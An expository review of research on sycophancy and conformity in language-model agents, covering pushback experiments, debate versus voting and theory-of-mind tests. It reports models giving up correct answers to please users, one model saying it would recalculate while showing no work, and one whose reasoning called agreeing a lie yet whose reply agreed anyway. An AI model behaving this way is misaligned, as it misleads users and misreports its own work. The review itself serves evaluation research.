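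Two of the models resemble the invented agents. On arithmetic problems, where the correct answer is known, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworked the problem when the user pushed back. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without pushback, and in 70% to 91% after four of the six polite pushback lines. Between 85% and 94% of the reworked replies ended on the correct side. When the user mildly disputed its answer, it gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 65 percentage points.

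Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without checking. When the user confidently stated the opposite view, it switched to that view in 98% of the replies that showed no work, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one replay it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new value that was wrong.

An agent's earlier written work can also make its answers firmer without making them more accurate. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with texts of their own. After a full and correct derivation, pushback raised the rate of changed answers by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 after the result alone. But a derivation with a planted error also made Sonnet less likely to change the resulting wrong answer, at least when users only disputed the answer. Sonnet still corrected the flawed derivation in 57% of replies to one such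 objection and 38% of replies to another. The benefit of a correct derivation is a tentative finding because it did not clearly recur on new problems.

### Whether the agent can check the claim

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked which questions make a model give in. They put 200 questions to eight models with reasoning switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user pressed the model three times to accept a particular answer, under 13 conditions: plain repetition, eight fallacies such as appeals to popularity, and four emotional framings. Two judge models labelled nearly 104,000 replies, including those from two models that repeated the test with maximum reasoning.

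| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model ended up endorsing it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that a single clue refutes | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for a quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes at least four clues to refute | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

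The kind of question explained far more of the variation than anything else. Removing it from a statistical model of these results lowered the fit score of 0.523 by 0.485, while removing the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139 and removing the user's tactic lowered it by 0.009. An average over all six rows would mean very little, especially since endorsing somebody's personal choice is often not a mistake.

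The puzzles are the most informative part because Yang and colleagues could measure how hard each false claim was to check. They used a program to find the smallest number of clues that together ruled out the wrong answer being pushed. The models accepted that answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to rule it out, and in 48.0% when they had to combine 12 or 16 clues.

Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't solve the puzzle. The researchers called a puzzle solvable for a model if its first answer was correct in at least 80% of the other conditions, and unsolvable if it was correct in at most 20%. On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about solvable puzzles and 35.5% of conversations about unsolvable ones. Deferring to a confident user is a much smaller fault when the model can't work out the answer than when it can, and it may be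 no fault if the user is likely to know. But some of these apparent concessions may be chance, because a model that guesses afresh each time will sometimes give the user's answer, and the study had no condition without pushback to show how often that happens.

With maximum reasoning, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna accepted a wrong answer to any puzzle or system of equations. On the harder puzzles, Sonnet's rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 19.2% to zero and Luna's from 12.5% to zero, while Luna's share of correct first answers rose from 24.4% to 98.1%. Sonnet's drop overstates its improvement because it ran out of tokens on some of the largest problems. Among only the conversations observed in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 points. On personal choices, reasoning lowered Sonnet's endorsement rate from 44.2% to 25.2% but hardly affected Luna's, which was still 89.6%.

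On questions with a known solution, every answer that agents were pushed toward was wrong. The study therefore covers only half of the crossed design, and an agent that ignored everyone would have scored perfectly on those questions.

The two October papers report different effects of wording, but their results can both be explained if models respond mainly to whether the user supplies an answer to adopt, and little to the rhetoric around it. Yang and colleagues found that fallacies and emotional appeals had no more effect than plain repetition (12.9% and 13.2% against 15.0%). Their user named the wanted answer in every condition, and only the introduction to it varied. Huang and Zhang compared naming an answer with merely objecting, and found that the wording changed the ranking of the models.

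The same change of answer can be reasonable for an agent that was unsure and unreasonable for one that was confident. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time disputes an agent's answer. If the agent was 55% sure, its confidence should fall to 34%, and it should change its answer. If it was 95% sure, it should still be 89% sure afterwards. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) uses this distinction to split conformity in seven models into a part associated with the model's uncertainty and a sycophantic part. Evaluators should compare two agents on questions about which they are equally unsure.

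### Evidence and pressure that favour the same conclusion

In a real thread, an objection often contains a fact and a demand together. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separated the two by writing four versions of each scenario: with evidence, with pressure, with both and with neither. The evidence and the pressure favour the same conclusion, so only a comparison of the versions can show which one moved the model. The effect of evidence is the average of its effects with and without pressure:

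E = ½ [(evidence alone − neither) + (both − pressure alone)]

The effect of pressure, P, is calculated the same way, with evidence and pressure swapped. Suppose the evidence is the council's notice, and the pressure comes from a roadworks contractor who wants A to blame something else for the delay. A puts the probability that something else caused the delay at 30% with neither, 60% with the notice alone, 40% with the contractor alone and 65% with both. Then E is (30 + 25)/2 = 27.5 points and P is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 points, so A responds much more to the notice than to the contractor.

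Guo and Cui tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, on 36 scenarios from fields such as healthcare and finance. They asked for a probability, a choice (support, oppose or uncertain) and a recommended action. Effects on choices and actions can range from −1 to 1. Qwen's choices followed evidence (0.352) more than pressure (0.116). Its recommended actions followed pressure (0.182), with no clear effect of evidence (−0.042). Such an agent could be convinced by the notice that the roadworks weren't to blame, and still write whatever letter the contractor wanted. However, in a separate comparison on the same scenarios, evidence outweighed pressure in Qwen's actions by 0.298. The results presumably conflict because the researchers sampled the model's answers with different settings.

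The control for pressure is easy to get wrong. In one version, the stakeholder took no side but encouraged the model to judge by the evidence. Compared with this control, pressure seemed to push Qwen's choices slightly in the opposite direction (−0.130). The effect was in the direction of the pressure (0.082) when the comparison was a stakeholder who gave no guidance. The first control had also changed the model's behaviour, so subtracting it made ordinary compliance look like resistance. In the bus thread, the neutral version should have the contractor speak without telling A how to decide.

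Telling a model to resist pressure can also make it contrary. When Guo and Cui told a third model, Gemma3-12B, to ignore pressure, its probabilities moved 9.0 points less in the direction of the pressure but 6.7 points more in total. Some of its answers now moved away from whatever the stakeholder wanted. Those shifts are still a response to pressure, but a test that measured only agreement would have shown an improvement.

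### The risk of a first failure in each round

If the user keeps objecting, the evaluator also needs to know when an agent gives in. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, answers this by calculating a separate risk for each round:

h(t) = first failures in round t / threads with no failure before round t

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

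The first quantity is called the hazard, and the second is the share of threads that survive t rounds. Suppose A defends a correct answer in 100 threads and gives in during the first round in 20 of them, so the hazard is 20%. A technical fault then ends 10 of the other 80 threads. In the second round, A gives up its answer in 7 of the remaining 70, a hazard of 10%. The estimated survival over both rounds is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Counting the 10 interrupted threads as successes would give 73%, and excluding them would give 70%. The method uses each thread for as long as it lasted and assumes that the interrupted ones were no more likely than the others to fail later.

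In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to 25 turns in which a language model played a stubborn, mistaken user. The simulated user read each reply and picked its next argument from a menu of 24 tactics. A conversation ended in "collapse" when the tested model asserted the user's false belief in its own voice. On 100 questions containing a false assumption, between 65% and 97% of conversations with the four commercial models collapsed by turn 25.

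Tang and colleagues stress that collapse rates rise with the length of the conversation, but a cumulative rate can never fall. The table gives the hazard, which is more revealing, for blocks of turns. It is calculated from the paper's cumulative rates after excluding conversations in which the model's first reply already lacked the correct position.

| Model | Turns 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
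|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |

For all four models, the risk was lower after turn 10 than before it, though Gemini's last three figures are based on seven conversations or fewer. The risk could fall this way even if the models didn't grow firmer as they went on. Suppose half of the questions carry a 50% risk in every round and the other half carry none. The overall risk falls from 25% to 17% to 10% over three rounds because the risky questions drop out first.

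Even so, a test that stops at turn 5 misses many failures, and an adaptive user finds more of them than fixed scripts do. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed in 20% of conversations by turn 5 with fixed scripts and in 50% with the adaptive user. That helps explain why these rates are so much higher than the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for factual questions with three scripted pushes. The questions also differ, since a false assumption within a question is harder to spot than a wrong answer to a common one.

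Models weakened their position on 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal and on 20% to 26% of turns with the other tactics. This gap may overstate the effect of emotional appeals, because the simulated user chose each tactic after reading the model's reply and may have turned to emotion when the model was already weakening its position. Yang and colleagues assigned the tactics in advance and found no such effect, which is better evidence about what the appeals themselves do.

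The judge's errors also add up over a long conversation. If a judge wrongly reports a collapse on 1% of turns, it will report at least one false collapse in 21% of conversations with 24 rounds of pushback. In a check of 100 turns, a human disagreed with SPINE's judge on 12. SPINE also has no 25-turn conversations without pushback for comparison, so length alone may account for some of the failures.

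Models sometimes collapsed, meaning they gave up a correct position, without being persuaded. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect metal, then agreed at turn 12 that they weigh the cars. In its reasoning trace, it called agreeing a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. In the models with readable traces, the correct position still appeared in the trace in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined.

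Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, used survival analysis to predict when models would abandon correct answers. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions and faced up to eight objections after each correct first answer. The risk of a first wrong answer rose sharply when a user message differed greatly in meaning from the previous one. However, the messages followed eight templates, so a large difference may partly show which template came next, such as one that suggests a wrong answer. A warning system built on these signals raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that had one, and a false alert in 19% of the others.

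Li and colleagues' further claim that accumulated change in a conversation protected against failure is doubtful. The total grows with every round, so a conversation that fails in round two has had little chance to accumulate any, and some of their statistical models used totals for whole conversations. In the same paper, the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed soonest, after a median of 4.2 rounds.

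Survival analysis stops at the first failure, so it can't distinguish an agent that recovers from one that stays wrong. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) followed nine reasoning models through all eight rounds. Claude 4.5 abandoned a correct answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions, compared with 30 of 621 for GPT-OSS. In about half of Claude's 347 cases, it changed its answer once, then returned to the correct one and kept it. In another 94, it switched back and forth. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective attacks on every model, which fits the explanation that users succeed by giving the model an answer to adopt.

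Eight of the nine models held their answers better than GPT-4o on a score that penalizes early failures most. GPT-4o is an older model, so reasoning may not be the cause, and the comparison of the same models with reasoning on and off is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues also found that confidence, measured from the probabilities of the answer tokens, clustered around 93% and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answer varies, as Huang and Zhang did, is a more promising way to find where an agent is unsure.

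### Sympathy without agreement

Suppose the user missed a job interview because of Thursday's bus and is furious about the roadworks. A could answer that missing the interview must have been awful, but that the roadworks had ended by then. A judge looking for signs of yielding might give this answer a lower score because it is warm, although A conceded nothing.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that developers who train or select models by such scoring will end up with ones that hold to the facts but ignore the person. Their benchmark gives separate scores for sycophancy and for acknowledging what the user has shared. The sycophancy rules also distinguish resisting pressure from updating on evidence, and a model breaks the rule on updating if it refuses to revise its answer after the user supplies proof.

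Scoring sycophancy and acknowledgement separately showed that reducing one kind of failure can increase the other, which a single score would have hidden. Eight models each talked with a simulated user in 500 scenarios. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on sycophancy in 64.4% of the relevant scenarios and on acknowledgement in 5.5%. An instruction to put accuracy first cut sycophancy failures to 7.4% but raised acknowledgement failures to 41.8%. With a prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth, sycophancy failures were 24.9% and there were almost no acknowledgement failures. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that last prompt with their own rules in mind, so the result shows that a model can do both, but it doesn't show how well the prompt would work elsewhere.

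None of the eight models broke the rule on updating. They may accept proof readily, but the proof in these scenarios may also have been too obvious to reject. FIGS therefore can't show whether the accuracy prompt made models less likely to update on weaker evidence, such as two dates in a message from B.

### Where the tendency to give in comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people, and the models trained on their judgments, often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. If agreement earns a higher score than correction, training will strengthen agreement, whether or not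 anyone intended this. Shapira and colleagues derived this result in 2026, according to Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. They used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. They tested each copy on three sycophancy benchmarks, which gave nine comparisons. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points in OLMo's agreement with users' opinions, came from a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

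Example conversations are a plausible source of the sycophancy. All three models saw many more of them than preference pairs (43 times as many for SmolLM3), and for every model, the four training datasets that most strongly activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy were made up of example conversations. But many of the examples were written by other language models that had been through preference training, so human preferences could have reached the small models indirectly. Within the preference data, the replies people chose also leaned further in the sycophantic direction than the ones they rejected. The results are consistent with preference training having a minor direct effect on these models, but they don't show how much it contributed indirectly.

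The results for the earliest training stage need the most caution. On the benchmark that challenges factual answers, models that had only learned to predict text changed correct answers to incorrect ones at rates of 59% to 78%, more than they did after fine-tuning. Imitating human conversation may already have taught these models to back down, or their answers may be unstable even without a challenge. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it has no version without the challenge.

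Yang and colleagues also left out the cases in which pushback turned a wrong answer into a right one, so a training stage that made a model more open to correction could look the same in their figures as one that changed nothing. Running the full crossed design on each released copy would show at which stage a model starts to respond differently to the council's notice than to "I don't think that's right".

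## Testing whether arguments or majorities move an agent in a group

A single user can pressure an agent or give it evidence. A group can do both, and the agent may also learn that four participants disagree with it before it reads any of their reasons.

Researchers usually study groups of language-model agents through multi-agent debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the procedure. Several agents first answer a question separately. Each agent then receives the others' responses from the previous round and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

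Suppose five agents debate why Thursday's buses were late. At first, three blame a driver shortage and two, including agent A, blame roadworks. By the end, all five blame the driver shortage. The majority's arguments may have persuaded A. But A might also have dropped the roadworks explanation on a second look even if nobody had disagreed, joined the larger group without using any of the arguments, or lost track of its own reasoning in a long prompt.

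### Four versions of the second round

An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by saving the thread after A's first answer and running the second round in four copies of it. The table shows invented results for 100 such threads.

| What A receives before it answers again | Threads in which A switches to the driver shortage | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider, with no news of the others | 12 | The effect of asking again |
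| The others' positions | 30 | Knowing the positions: 30 − 12 = 18 |
| The others' positions and arguments | 50 | Adding the arguments: 50 − 30 = 20 |
| The others' positions and irrelevant text as long as the arguments | 34 | What the arguments say: 50 − 34 = 16 |

Only 16 of the 50 conversions depend on the arguments' content, and 4 come from the extra text. Without the controls, the evaluator might credit the arguments with all 50. Even the 16 may not reflect good reasoning, because a bad argument can also change an agent's answer. The evaluator still has to compare good arguments with bad ones, as in the tests with a single user.

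The irrelevant text needs to be chosen carefully. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave agents reasoning that their peers had written about unrelated problems. This text looks like an argument, but they acknowledge that it may contain a useful method of calculation. A meaningless sentence repeated many times avoids that problem but is easier to ignore. They tested teams of ten copies of a small model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics and science questions. Debate was no more accurate than letting each agent reconsider alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

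### How often agents change with no peers at all

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the first three versions in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of them, and the researchers followed up 5,200 first answers to 1,040 of those questions.

| Version | Answers changed | Accuracy of individual agents | Accuracy of the majority vote on all 4,900 questions |
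|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Reconsider alone | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| See positions | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| See positions and arguments | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

When agents reconsidered alone, they changed more than a third of their answers. This rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so an evaluator can't use another study's rate as a baseline. Arguments made individual agents slightly more accurate, but the group's vote was no more accurate than when agents reconsidered alone, because arguments turned 107 wrong group answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones.

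Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' positions. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer when alone, or 29.3%. The figure probably overstates the influence of peers, because an unstable agent may keep its answer in one run and change it in the next by chance. The study's counts also imply 581 cases of the reverse, where the agent changed its answer when alone but kept it after seeing the positions. Agreement from peers may have led some of these agents to keep their answers, but chance presumably explains many of the cases. The overall rate of change was 9.9 points higher when the agent saw the positions, which is a more cautious estimate of how many extra changes they caused. Running the agent alone twice would show how much apparent conformity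 chance can produce.

Conformity also isn't always harmful. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

The arguments did little to help agents tell right answers from wrong ones. Agents that saw only positions switched from a wrong answer to a correct one 33.1% of the time when a peer offered one, and from a correct answer to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. When agents also saw arguments, these rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. All four rates are adjusted for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. Agents favoured correct answers even without arguments, presumably because of what they already knew, and the arguments made them more willing to adopt both right and wrong answers.

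In another experiment, a single peer offered a wrong answer with different kinds of support. The table shows the percentage of 500 cases in which each model adopted that answer.

| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text that did not address the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
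| A plausible but wrong argument about the problem | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Compared with a bare claim, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. All three models adopted it most often when the peer gave a wrong argument that addressed the problem. They responded to what the peer wrote, but were often misled by it. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates would be lower in ordinary debates. Length could also account for part of the increase from generic text to wrong argument, because the wrong argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, which was itself about 130 tokens longer than the bare claim.

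### Agreeing with a message without changing an answer

Agents can also say that they agree or disagree without changing their position. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied this with 50 political and social survey questions that have no correct answer. The groups consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models from other developers. Two or three members debated at a time. On each turn, an instruction told the model to be friendly or hostile, or left the tone open. The model then wrote a reply and separately recorded its current answer to the survey question and how far it agreed with the message it was answering.

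The tone of the instructions strongly affected how much agreement the models reported. Under friendly instructions, they reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. An outside judge, reading only the messages, mostly confirmed these reports. But in the two-member debates, models changed their answer on only 4% to 5% of turns. Across all the groups, 92% to 97% of final answers matched the first ones.

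In 300 cases, Qian also told one model in a pair to argue against its partner's central conclusion. The partner disagreed far more often than in the same debates without this instruction (76.0% against 25.7%), but it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Qian did not measure how often the partner would have changed its answer without any debate, so even these few changes may not be due to the other model.

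In another test, Qwen and Inkling rated their own earlier statement from 1 to 7, once after the opponent's message and once after a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length. The opponent's message lowered Qwen's rating from 6.76 to 5.54 and Inkling's from 6.99 to 6.79. Qwen usually kept its answer, so a count of changed answers would not show that it had become less sure. Replacing the message with neutral text removed the opponent's position as well as the argument, so Qwen may have reacted to the disagreement itself. The fourth version in the bus example keeps the positions in place for this reason.

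The agents in Hao and colleagues' study changed their answers far more often than the agents in Qian's. Hao and colleagues followed up only on questions where copies of the same model disagreed, so the model was probably unsure of many of them. Qian's questions asked for opinions, and the models were newer. Stating an answer may also have fixed those models' positions. The probability of Qwen's initial answer was 45.9% when Qwen had seen only the question, and 93.0% before its first debate turn, when the prompt included that answer. On opinion questions, keeping an answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

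### How voting produces most of the gain

Groups of agents often answer more accurately than one agent, but this does not by itself show that they reason together, because a vote can produce the same improvement without any discussion. If five agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 68% of the time.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate among five agents averaged 73.8%, and a vote on the five agents' first answers averaged 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

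They also explain why debate might add nothing on average. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each answer. Suppose agent A has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers and adds one to the matching count for each. If four are right, its probability of answering correctly rises to 70%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. When the agents start with the same beliefs, A sees three right answers on average, so its probability stays at 60% on average. This is the martingale property from the tests of belief updating.

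The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it shows only that debate can't help groups of such agents. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote, under the assumption that agents use one another's responses to infer the concept behind the question.

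A fair test also has to use as many answers in the vote as in the debate. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine answers, so *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared such debates with a vote on nine separate answers. Across 23 open models and four tasks, single agents averaged 80.4%, debates 84.4% and votes 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because agents had to reread one another's messages. Debate first scored 1.8 points below voting, but long transcripts had overflowed some models' context windows without warning. Fixing this made the two about equal. An evaluator should check for the same fault, since agents can't be persuaded by arguments they never receive.

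Other comparisons also favour voting or find little difference. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons with equal token budgets, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the budget was large. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead on average, though many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

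These comparisons show that a better group score isn't evidence of persuasion, but they can't show that agents ignore arguments. Agents can learn from one another in a debate and still do no better than a vote.

### When the minority is right

Voting fails when most agents are wrong, even if one agent has the decisive evidence. If four agents blame the roadworks and only agent B knows the roadworks ended on Tuesday, a vote discards B's information. Debate could spread it, provided the others can recognize why it matters.

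How often this would help depends on how often the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the models were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5%). The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, and always picking the right side of a split would have raised this to 84.3%.

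Always siding with the dissenter would have done more harm than good, so the researchers trained a small program to predict when to do so. It used 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter held its position throughout and whether it introduced new arguments. When the program overturned the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. Using a language model to judge the same debates gave worse results than keeping the majority's answer.

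The program's gains are less certain than they look. For each benchmark, the researchers picked whichever cut-off for overturning a vote gave the largest gain, using the same predictions they then scored. This made a loss unlikely, since a high enough cut-off overturns almost no votes. Eight of the 22 features came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments or were calculated from it, so the program still relied on a language model to judge the arguments.

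Agents can sometimes correct a wrong majority. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But the mixed teams did about one point worse than a vote on answers the same models gave separately. Hao and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they set the peers' answers themselves. GPT-4o was right in 5.6% of cases when none of its four peers had the correct answer, 14.0% when one did and 61.2% when two did.

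Debate should therefore help most when group members have different information that the others can check. Qian suggests giving agents different sources or tools, though none of these researchers tested this directly. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence, but in an ordinary thread someone first has to find out which answers are correct.

### Whether agents guess the purpose of the experiment

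In November 2026, Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues from the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest reported in *npj Complexity* that five language models were more open to social influence than people. The researchers gave the models two tasks from earlier experiments with people: judging energy policies (277 participants) and deciding whether to switch to a messaging app (284 participants). Each task included the number of others who supported the policy or used the app. The models generally needed fewer supporters or users than people did to make the same choice. The Russian newspaper Век describes the study in *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026).

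The researchers then used the survey answers to simulate how a choice would spread through 18 networks based on real friendships among American teenagers. Across 155,520 simulations, more people and agents adopted the choice as the share of agents grew. No agents joined a real network. The tasks resemble the positions-only version of a debate, since participants saw how many others had made a choice but never discussed it with them, so the results don't show how the models would respond to an argument.

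Models may also recognize this kind of task from psychology textbooks and answer as they think a participant should. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, September 2026 version) reviewed 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. When six current models read the original instructions, they identified the study's purpose in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% of cases for studies of conformity and peer influence. An agent that knows the purpose might reproduce the famous result or try to appear independent.

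The review asked models to identify an experiment's purpose, so it doesn't show that they would think of it unprompted. But when researchers reran an experiment on whether an enemy's enemy becomes a friend, agents often cited the relevant theory in their reasoning. The researchers then hid the purpose, gave the agents personal profiles and let them infer relationships from conversation. The share of relationships that fitted the theory fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Inferring relationships from conversation made almost no difference on its own, so hiding the purpose and adding profiles seem to have mattered more.

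Another rerun tested the herd effect, the tendency to switch to a popular answer. The original prompt told an agent how many others had chosen each option. When agents had to learn this from a round-table discussion instead, they switched less, and in some conditions the effect vanished. The odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high with the original prompt. For example, if 30% of agents switched after the discussion, about 40% would switch after reading the numbers. Agents may have switched less because a discussion makes the majority harder to see, so the result doesn't prove that they had been acting out a known experiment.

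The review reran only five experiments, all chosen partly because they broke at least one of its rules, so the reruns don't show how many of the 576 results would vanish. Not every result disappeared, since in a simulation of how social networks grow, a few agents still attracted many more connections than most when the prompt no longer stated how popular each one was. The problem was much simpler in a fake-news experiment, where the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias. Removing that line cut the share who believed the news from 56.1% to 32.8%.

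An evaluator can give separate copies of the agent the same thread and ask them what the experiment is testing. If most copies say "conformity", the evaluator should disguise the task, perhaps by adding ordinary forum business and asking about the buses only in passing. The disguised version should state just as clearly how many participants disagree, or the two versions won't be comparable.

### When following the majority is reasonable

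Other agents' answers are evidence if those agents are likely to be right and reached their answers independently. Suppose A is 70% sure that the roadworks delayed the buses. Three other agents, each right 60% of the time, checked the street separately and say something else caused the delay. Each report divides A's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the three together lower them from 2.33 to 0.69, and A's confidence should fall to 41%. A should then change its answer, even if none of the three gave an argument.

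If two of them only repeated what the third had said, A has just one new piece of evidence, and its confidence should fall only to 61%. Copies of the same model fall somewhere between these cases. Even if they haven't read one another's answers, they learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement among five copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people who each looked at the street.

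A majority can also be less reliable than one of its members. If each of five independent agents is right only 40% of the time on a question with two answers, their majority is right 32% of the time. If A can read the council's notice, A should give it more weight than the votes of agents who haven't seen it.

The number of people making a choice is sometimes a good reason to make the same one. A messaging app is more useful if one's friends already use it, so a model that switches because many of its contacts have may be making a sensible decision. Supporting an energy policy because many others do is harder to justify, since a policy doesn't usually work better because more people approve of it.

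An evaluator can test whether an agent makes these distinctions by keeping the number of objectors fixed and changing where their information came from. In one version of the bus thread, three agents say they each visited the street. In the other, all three say they read the same post. A should change its view more in the first version. If it changes its view equally in both, it is probably just counting the objectors.

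## Testing whether an agent can act on a model of another mind

To tell three independent witnesses from three people who read the same post, A has to work out what each of them has seen and what they believe as a result. Psychologists test a simple form of this ability in children with a false-belief story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. Somebody moves the marble to a box while she is away. A child who predicts that Sally will look in the basket seems to understand that her belief is out of date.

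However, as Moore and colleagues point out, the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the same answer without attributing any belief to Sally. A language model can get the answer even more easily, because psychology texts retell the story with its answer. The test therefore can't distinguish an associative model of Sally from a causal one, since both would pass.

### Altered stories

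In 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about what passing such tests showed, a dispute Keller and Eisenmann summarize. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, though it had probably seen many of the tests in training.

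Tomer Ullman altered the stories instead. In one standard version, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that they would expect chocolate. Pi and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of these errors came from missing knowledge of the physical scene. A model trained only on text may not infer that people can see through a transparent bag, and many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly.

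But spelling it out nearly gives away the answer, because a person who can see the popcorn knows it is there. A cleaner check is to ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the person can see what is in the bag. If the model says yes but still predicts that the person expects chocolate, its error can't come from not knowing what the person can see.

Models that reason before answering handle altered stories better, but not reliably. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. All of them did almost perfectly on the classic stories. On the 14 altered items, Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning,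 Claude answered that Jake now believed the box held shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why.

Almost every model failed four of the 14 items. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is presumably in plain view, so Adu should see it when he comes home. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the room. The models would also make this mistake if they recognized the plot and gave its usual answer. Asking them whether Adu can see the flower would help to distinguish between these explanations.

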